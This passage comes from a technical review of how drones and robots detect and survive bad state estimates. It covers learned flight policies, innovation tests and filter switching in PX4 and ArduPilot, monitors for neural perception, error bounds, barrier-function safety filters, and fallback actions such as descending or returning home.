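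Policies without such software can also fly in places where they were not trained. In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026), a drone flies to the place shown in a goal image. It reached the goal in 82.3 per cent of 1,000 test flights across 100 unfamiliar environments, and in 84 per cent of 25 real flights in an unfamiliar indoor space. These rates are lower than SkyDreamer's, but SkyDreamer had trained on the tracks it flew.

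### Whether the estimate has disappeared

One view is that a network flying without a separate estimator still estimates the drone's state internally. A drone that loses sight of every gate still needs some record of its speed and direction. Zhao and colleagues gave their policy a memory so that it could infer velocity and displacement from past readings. SkyDreamer's decoder recovers position and velocity from the network's memory fairly accurately.

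The training methods support this view. The critic networks in Geles and in Zhao both needed the true state. *Crazyflow* (2026), which presents a drone simulator, trains a camera-based policy that must also predict its own state. The paper reports that this extra task was critical for stable training. The image-goal policy also learned from information about geometry and motion.

If the network now estimates the state internally, that estimate can still be wrong. SkyDreamer learned from sequences of 256 steps, just under three seconds, and some of its decoded motor properties drifted during simulated flights of 22 seconds. False gates in the image are also still a problem. A network may learn to ignore some bad inputs, but engineers cannot adjust a rejection threshold or check a covariance as they can with a Kalman filter.

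The opposing view is that many tasks do not need a full state estimate. A drone that can see the next gate can steer by the gate's direction and apparent size. If someone moves the gate by half a metre, a drone that relies on the gate's mapped position may fly into the frame, while one that steers by the image can adjust. When Geles and colleagues displaced gates by up to 50 cm in simulation, their policy still completed many flights, although a policy given each gate's true relative position did better. Their policy also has almost no memory, so a bad image cannot leave a lasting error in a stored position. Zhao's version without memory still succeeded in most attempts, so current readings are enough for much of a recovery.

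A policy may not use every quantity that a decoder can read from its network. In some of SkyDreamer's training runs, the decoded motor and camera properties were less accurate or drifted noticeably, yet the drone flew about as well. The policy must have either tolerated those errors or relied on information that the decoder did not show. Researchers could test whether the policy uses its encoded velocity by altering the part of the memory that holds it and checking whether the motor commands change accordingly. Verraest and colleagues do not report such a test.

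Which view fits better depends on the task. A policy may need very little stored state information while the target stays in view. Once the target disappears or the drone has to return to an earlier position, the policy has to rely on memory, which then serves as an estimator.

This also affects how engineers can investigate a crash. With a separate estimator, they can give the controller the true state and see what it would have done. The policy of Geles and colleagues has no input for a state, so engineers could only give it corrected images. They can compare SkyDreamer's decoded position with the true one, but correcting it would affect only the rule for moving on to the next gate, because the motor commands come from the memory, which would still contain the error.

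## Detecting a bad estimate in time to act

Training can make a controller more tolerant of bad estimates, but a large enough error will cause any controller that relies on the estimate to fail. The vehicle then needs a warning early enough to act on and a safe action that does not depend on the failed estimate. Most of the monitors in this section check conventional estimators or neural perception, so they can protect either a conventional controller or a learned policy.

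### False alarms and the cost of waiting

An innovation consistency test uses the same ratio as a gate, y²/S, but to decide whether the vehicle should stop using its whole estimate rather than whether to discard one measurement. A false alarm can therefore end the flight.

If the filter's assumptions are right, a Gaussian innovation exceeds three standard deviations 0.27 per cent of the time. At 100 readings a second, an alarm set at that limit would go off falsely about 970 times an hour on a single healthy signal. Engineers therefore make monitors raise an alarm only when the innovation stays over the limit. If successive innovations are independent, two in a row exceed it by chance about 2.6 times an hour, and three in a row about once in 140 hours.

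Three readings take only 30 ms, but successive innovations are rarely independent in flight. Vibration or a hard turn can push dozens of them the same way, so practical monitors wait longer. The autopilot ArduPilot divides each innovation by the gate's limit. According to its *EKF2 Estimation System*, good sensors typically give ratios below 0.3, and the filter rejects data when the ratio exceeds 1.

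ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes an alarm that triggers when two of the three ratios for position, velocity and compass stay above a threshold for one second. By default, a drone in autonomous flight then starts to land. Aggressive manoeuvres can trigger a needless landing if the threshold is as low as 0.6, but a higher threshold lets a drone that is flying away because its position estimate is wrong get further before it lands. At 15 m/s, the drone travels 15 m during the one-second wait alone.

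### Errors that leave the innovations small

Some errors produce no alarm at any threshold. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, show why for an aircraft that finds its pose from a camera image of the runway. A neural network marks the runway's corners, and software calculates the pose that fits them best. The remaining mismatch, or residual, is

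r = (I − HH†)(v + f)

where v is the noise and f the fault in the marked corners. H describes how a small change of pose moves the corners in the image, and H† is its least-squares inverse. The part of the fault that looks like a change of pose, HH†f, goes into the estimate and disappears from the residual.

If the network marks all four corners 10 pixels too far left, a yaw error of 0.08 degrees accounts for the shift almost perfectly with the simulated camera, so the residual stays near zero. But if another instrument supplies the attitude, the software can fit the shift only as sideways movement. That would move the near corners, 1 km away, four times as far in the image as the far corners at 4 km, so the fault leaves a visible residual. A filter can also compare the pose with its own prediction, which exposes a sudden fault but not one that develops slowly.

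Drift in VIO's unobservable directions goes undetected for the same reason. In *Borrowed Eyes* (2026), a camera on a four-legged robot tracked a small drone and sent it position data. When a person blocked the view, the drone continued on its IMU, and motion capture revealed drift that the drone's own filter could not detect. So the drone also had a timer that triggered an emergency landing after 4.5 seconds without position data, regardless of the filter's covariance.

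An error shared by the sensor and the model can also leave the innovations small. Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2026), in *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot*, describe IMU bias estimates as a "dumping ground" for such errors. They flew a drone fast and towards blank surfaces to make its VIO program fail. The true error exceeded the program's three-sigma bounds in two of the three directions.

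Software can at least detect when nothing is limiting the drift. In a straight tunnel, for example, lidar scans fix a vehicle's distance from the walls but may provide little information about its distance along the tunnel. *FIRE-LIVWO* (2026) calculates how strongly the scans constrain each direction. If the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is close to zero, one direction is almost unconstrained, and the software adds wheel odometry. It adds radar when the camera images become poor. In coal-mine tests, two programs without these checks diverged when the images deteriorated. The pebble-dropping drone of D'Angelo and colleagues also measures how much information is available. It makes a landmark only after a shortage persists, and uses hysteresis (separate thresholds for starting and stopping) to avoid reacting to brief fluctuations.

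### Voting and parallel filters

Redundant sensors make many faults easier to detect. PX4, another open-source autopilot, normally selects its sensors first and runs one filter on their data. This protects against a sensor that stops sending data, but not against one that sends wrong data. PX4 can instead run a filter for each combination of IMU and magnetometer (an electronic compass) and use the most consistent one. With two of each, it runs four filters. If one IMU saturates, the two filters that use it develop large innovations, and PX4 can switch to one of the others. With three IMUs, it can also compare each one with the median of the three, which isolates a bad gyroscope sooner.

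ArduPilot runs one filter for each IMU and switches when another filter has accumulated a sufficiently lower error. But the filters may share their other sensors. In an example from ArduPilot's *EKF3 Affinity and Lane Switching*, four filters each use a different IMU but share one barometer, although the vehicle carries three. If the shared barometer is wrong, all four height estimates can be wrong. Switching filters then won't help unless the software identifies the barometer as faulty.

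Even a small share of common-cause failures can make simultaneous sensor failures much more likely. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on a flight. If the failures are independent, two sensors fail together on about 3 flights in a million. If 1 per cent of failures have a cause that affects all three sensors, such as ice, that adds 10 flights in a million. A fourth sensor of the same type would not reduce those 10. Ariane 5's inertial units failed from a common cause, as did the Watchkeeper's lasers.

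Switching to a backup filter can also do harm. A thread on ArduPilot's forum, *EKF Velocity and POS error > EKF Lane switch > Scary in-flight AHRS error*, quotes a diagnosis by the developer Paul Riseborough. A satellite positioning error made the software switch to a second filter, whose gyroscope had developed a large offset before take-off. He wrote that the ground station should have warned the user about the unhealthy backup.

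When a sensor disagrees with the filter for long enough, the software must either reset the estimate to the sensor's reading or reject the sensor. If a range finder is the active source of height and disagrees for five seconds, PX4 resets its height estimate to the range reading. If another height source is active, PX4 declares the range finder faulty instead. ArduPilot resets to the satellite position after about seven seconds of disagreement, which is dangerous if the satellite position is wrong. PX4 has a mode that avoids such resets while other position or velocity sources remain, but this mode cannot detect a false satellite position at start-up, when there is nothing to compare that position with.

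### Checking readings against the vehicle's motion

An estimator can check a sensor against a model of the vehicle instead of a second sensor of the same type. The PX4 autopilot can check whether the range finder's reading changes at the estimated vertical speed. If a hanging payload blocks the range finder, the reading stays constant while the drone climbs, and PX4 rejects it. PX4 uses the sensor again once the reading's rate of change has matched the estimated vertical speed for at least a second, with the drone moving vertically at 0.5 m/s or more. The check assumes constant ground height, so PX4 runs it only when the drone isn't moving horizontally.

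MonoRace's saturation check needed a high threshold because its model of the drone could be more than 30 per cent wrong at racing speed. For a drone hovering at 1 g, a 30 per cent error is about 3 m/s², so the threshold could be much lower. Even so, an undetected error of 3 m/s² would shift the velocity estimate by 3 m/s in one second.

Lanegger and colleagues built a monitor that relies on the fact that a real drone's velocity changes fairly smoothly. When camera and IMU data conflict, the velocity estimate tends to jump back and forth between them. The monitor splits the last second of velocity estimates into frequencies and raises an alarm if there is too much power at high frequencies. They tested it on 23 minutes of outdoor flight with three conventional estimators.

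| Estimator | Faulty periods detected | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and IMU | 60% | 71% |
| Lidar and IMU | 58% | 84% |
| Radar and IMU | 51% | 61% |

The monitor has trouble with slow drift and complete sensor dropouts because they cause little jumping. The test is also limited, because the drone mostly flew very slowly and an estimator was usually labelled faulty when the other two disagreed with it. The paper does not report how long before a dangerous error the alarms came.

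A much smaller share of the alarms would be correct in ordinary service than in the labelled data, about 8 per cent of which was faulty. In one setting for the lidar estimator, the monitor detected 57 per cent of the faulty data and flagged 1.5 per cent of the healthy data. At those rates, if only 0.1 per cent of flight time were faulty, about 4 per cent of alarms would be correct.

### Monitors for neural perception

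A neural network can be wrong even when the sensors work, so some monitors look for images it is likely to misread. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these monitors on a network that finds runways in images. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the range the network was designed for. The second compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of visual variety) and number of edges with those of the training images. The third compared the network's internal activations with those from correct detections.

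The table converts the results for 2,212 synthetic images to numbers per 1,000. The network was wrong on 202 of them.

| Monitor | Errors caught (of 202) | Good images rejected (of 798) |
|---|---|---|
| Flight conditions | 46 | 159 |
| Image properties | 41 | 150 |
| Network activations | 40 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 311 |

Together the three monitors caught about half the errors and rejected 39 per cent of the good images. The first two did little better than chance. Of the images that the flight-conditions monitor rejected, 22 per cent had produced errors, compared with 20 per cent of all images. Of the 592 images that passed all three monitors, 18 per cent had produced errors. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of good images too high for safety-critical use.

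The monitors' performance on artificially damaged images varied with the type of damage. With medium defocus blur, the image-properties monitor rejected every image, including the 58 per cent that the network had read correctly. With light fog, it caught 89 of 242 errors per 1,000 images, and with medium frosted-glass blur, only 60 of 386. The activation monitor missed most errors on noisy images, catching 47 of 816 at the highest noise level. A monitor can therefore be good at detecting unfamiliar images but poor at detecting wrong answers.

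Similar detectors have had limited success with learned robot policies. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), five of them predicted a real robot's failures with balanced accuracies between about 0.54 and 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a much better result from a different approach, which combines a detector of erratic actions with a vision-language model that judges from video whether the robot is making progress. Together they detected all failures, with 13 per cent false alarms. These tests cover failures of every kind, not only those caused by bad estimates.

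A monitor that shares the controller's perception can miss the same objects. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a monitor that uses information from a learned driving planner. For one planner, the monitor detected only 12.5 per cent of collisions with objects the planner had missed, at an overall false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

### Allowing for the error in advance

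Engineers can also assume that some error will remain and calculate how much the vehicle can tolerate. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues calculate a protection level, a bound on the pose error that holds with a chosen probability even if the residual test misses a fault. It is

PL = g·λ + k·σ

The first term, g·λ, covers missed faults. λ is the size of fault, as measured in the residual, that the test would still miss with a small chosen probability, and g is the pose error per unit of residual for a fault in the worst direction. Their product is the pose error that such a fault would cause. The second term covers ordinary noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the pose and the acceptable risk determines k. If the protection level exceeds the error the aircraft can tolerate, the crew or autopilot must use another instrument.

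In simulation at a distance of 1 km, the protection level (the bound on position error) along the approach was over 400 m with four runway corners and less than 26 m with 30 points. The bound assumes Gaussian noise of known size, a known fault rate and independent faults. With four corners, it covers a fault in only one corner at a time, so it does not cover the case where a network mistakes a taxiway for the runway and misplaces all four. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assumed a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 per corner because nobody has measured the real rate.

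Robust control uses a bound on the estimation error to bound the drone's motion. Take the earlier linear controller, u = −4p̂ − 4v̂, and suppose its velocity estimate is exact and its position error never exceeds ε. If the drone starts at rest on its target, it stays within ε of the target, however the error varies. This guarantee requires the error bound to hold everywhere the drone goes, including places a wrong estimate takes it. For a learned policy, engineers would have to calculate the possible motions using the network's own response, which is much harder.

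A safety filter leaves the controller alone and changes only its unsafe commands. Many use a control barrier function, which measures how far the vehicle is from danger and limits how fast that margin may shrink. Suppose a drone must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall, its estimated distance is d̂, and its speed towards the wall follows commands immediately. One such filter limits that speed to

v ≤ d̂ − ε − 0.5

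in metres per second. With d̂ = 2 m and ε = 0.3 m, the limit is 1.2 m/s, and the drone stops at an estimated 0.8 m. If the true error is within 0.3 m, the real distance is at least 0.5 m. If the estimate is 0.9 m too large, the drone hits the wall.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes measurement-robust filters, which apply this principle and require a known bound on the error. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) warns that with VIO, uncertainty grows between global position updates and can make safety guarantees meaningless unless the filter allows for it. But a larger margin can leave no safe command. In a corridor 1.5 m wide, a drone that must stay 0.5 m from both walls has no permitted position once the error bound ε exceeds 0.25 m.

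Some newer filters adjust their margins in flight. According to *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026), once the estimation error passes a certain level, one such method guarantees only that a drone stays inside an enlarged version of the safe region, so it may come closer to a wall than intended. The method in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also accounts for motor limits, by checking that a backup controller could still keep the vehicle's true state safe.

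### Learning the bound from data

Conformal prediction gives an error bound without assuming Gaussian noise. Engineers collect n perception errors, sort them from smallest to largest, and set ε to the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. A new error then exceeds ε with probability at most δ. With 99 errors and δ = 5 per cent, ε is the 95th smallest error.

The exact assumption is exchangeability, which means the old errors and the new one are equally likely to have occurred in any order. Consecutive video frames violate it because their errors are correlated. Thousands of frames from one sunny flight may mostly describe that flight. Engineers can instead use the largest error from each flight as a single data point. The bound then covers all of a new flight with 95 per cent probability, if the flights are exchangeable. This requires at least 19 calibration flights, and with exactly 19,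 ε is the largest error in any of them.

A bound that holds for single frames is much weaker than one that covers many frames together. To cover 300 frames with 95 per cent probability, without assuming independence, engineers can allow each frame a failure probability of 0.05/300, which requires about 6,000 measured errors for calibration. The guarantee no longer applies in a new scene, such as fog after calibration in clear weather, although the software still uses the same error bound ε. A new controller can also invalidate the guarantee by flying the vehicle to places with different views.

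*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Turnquist, 2025) reduces unnecessary caution by calculating separate bounds for different parts of the state space, so that the bound can be tight where perception is good and loose where it is poor. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses conformal bounds in a safety controller, but it also assumes that the measurement noise has a maximum and that the equations of the vehicle and the estimator are known. A network that turns images into poses may not meet these assumptions.

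### What each fallback still needs

An alarm helps only if the vehicle can still do something safe. In PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a multirotor that loses its position estimate in autonomous flight tries to return home, then to land under position control, and finally to descend. The table compares these actions with some others.

| Action | What it still needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
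| Return home | Global position and home position | Follows a false satellite position |
| Land under position control | Local position | Follows drift |
| Brake to a stop | Velocity and attitude | Can brake in the wrong direction |
| Hold altitude | Height and attitude | Drifts with the wind |
| Descend | Attitude | Drifts with the wind and cannot avoid obstacles |
| Release a parachute | An alarm and enough height | Gives up control of the landing point |

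PX4's *Descend Mode (Multicopter)* works without a position or height estimate. The drone holds its attitude as it descends, but a 5 m/s wind could carry it up to 250 m sideways during a descent from 50 m at 1 m/s. An aeroplane cannot hover, so PX4's *Descend Mode (Fixed-Wing)* makes it circle at a fixed bank angle while waiting for the estimate to recover, and then descend.

Before version 1.16, PX4's last-resort Descend mode required a valid altitude estimate, so it was unavailable when that estimate failed. A developer explained this in the forum thread *Sudden Motor Stop Mid-Air*, after a user asked why a drone without a height reference should stop its motors instead of descending. DART's collision-avoidance function had a similar flaw, because it used the same false navigation data as the controller.

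A check for bad estimates can fail if it relies on the filter's own estimate of its error. PX4 declares the position lost if no suitable sensor data arrive for a set time, or if the filter's estimated error exceeds a limit. If data keep arriving, an overconfident filter may never meet either condition.

Even Descend can fail if the attitude estimate is wrong, because the drone may direct its thrust sideways or down. According to ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter (EKF)*, the software runs a simpler attitude estimator in the background. That can help if the main filter has diverged, but not if both receive false gyroscope data. Even a 1-degree tilt error makes a drone that holds itself "level" accelerate sideways at 0.17 m/s², which would move it 8.5 m in 10 seconds without air resistance.

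Handing over to a simpler controller helps if the new controller needs less information or the old one was at fault. Replacing a learned policy with a conventional controller that uses the same false position probably changes little, since the two gave similar results in Zhang and Jiao's blackout tests. Their recovery module improved the results by changing where the drone flew. Saxena, Kurtz and Hebert (2017), in *Learning robust failure response for autonomous vision based flight*, had already trained a quadrotor to choose recovery manoeuvres for particular vision failures.

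Software can also briefly replace a bad estimate with a prediction. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) describes software that does this when a monitor rejects an image of a nearby person. The software makes new predictions only after a run of valid images, because otherwise it would soon be predicting the person's movement from its own earlier predictions.

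Pausing and trying again works well if the vehicle can wait safely. In *RTK-Vision PPO for Autonomous Micro UAV Recovery on an Airborne Carrier* (2026), a learned policy lands a small drone on a larger one, and a safety check pauses the descent if the camera loses the landing marker. In an outdoor experiment, the drone landed in six of seven missions, and in the other the check stopped it before contact.

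A false alarm can do little harm in such cases. In *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* (2026), a safety barrier sends a drone back to a hover if it approaches the deck too fast. The camera's velocity estimate was about 0.49 seconds late. When it was time to cut the thrust, the estimate averaged 0.53 m/s, while the true closing speed was 0.27 m/s. The barrier interrupted ten landings too early, but all ten succeeded on the second descent. The delay was harmless because the drone was slowing down. If the deck had suddenly risen towards the drone, the late estimate would have been too low and the alarm too late.

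Better detection helps little without good recovery. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) studied a simulated robot that performs several learned skills in a row and can end one in a state unsuitable for the next. The system scored 0.265 with its learned monitor and 0.226 with exact timing from the simulator. The score rose to 0.518 when the simulator moved the robot directly into a suitable state.
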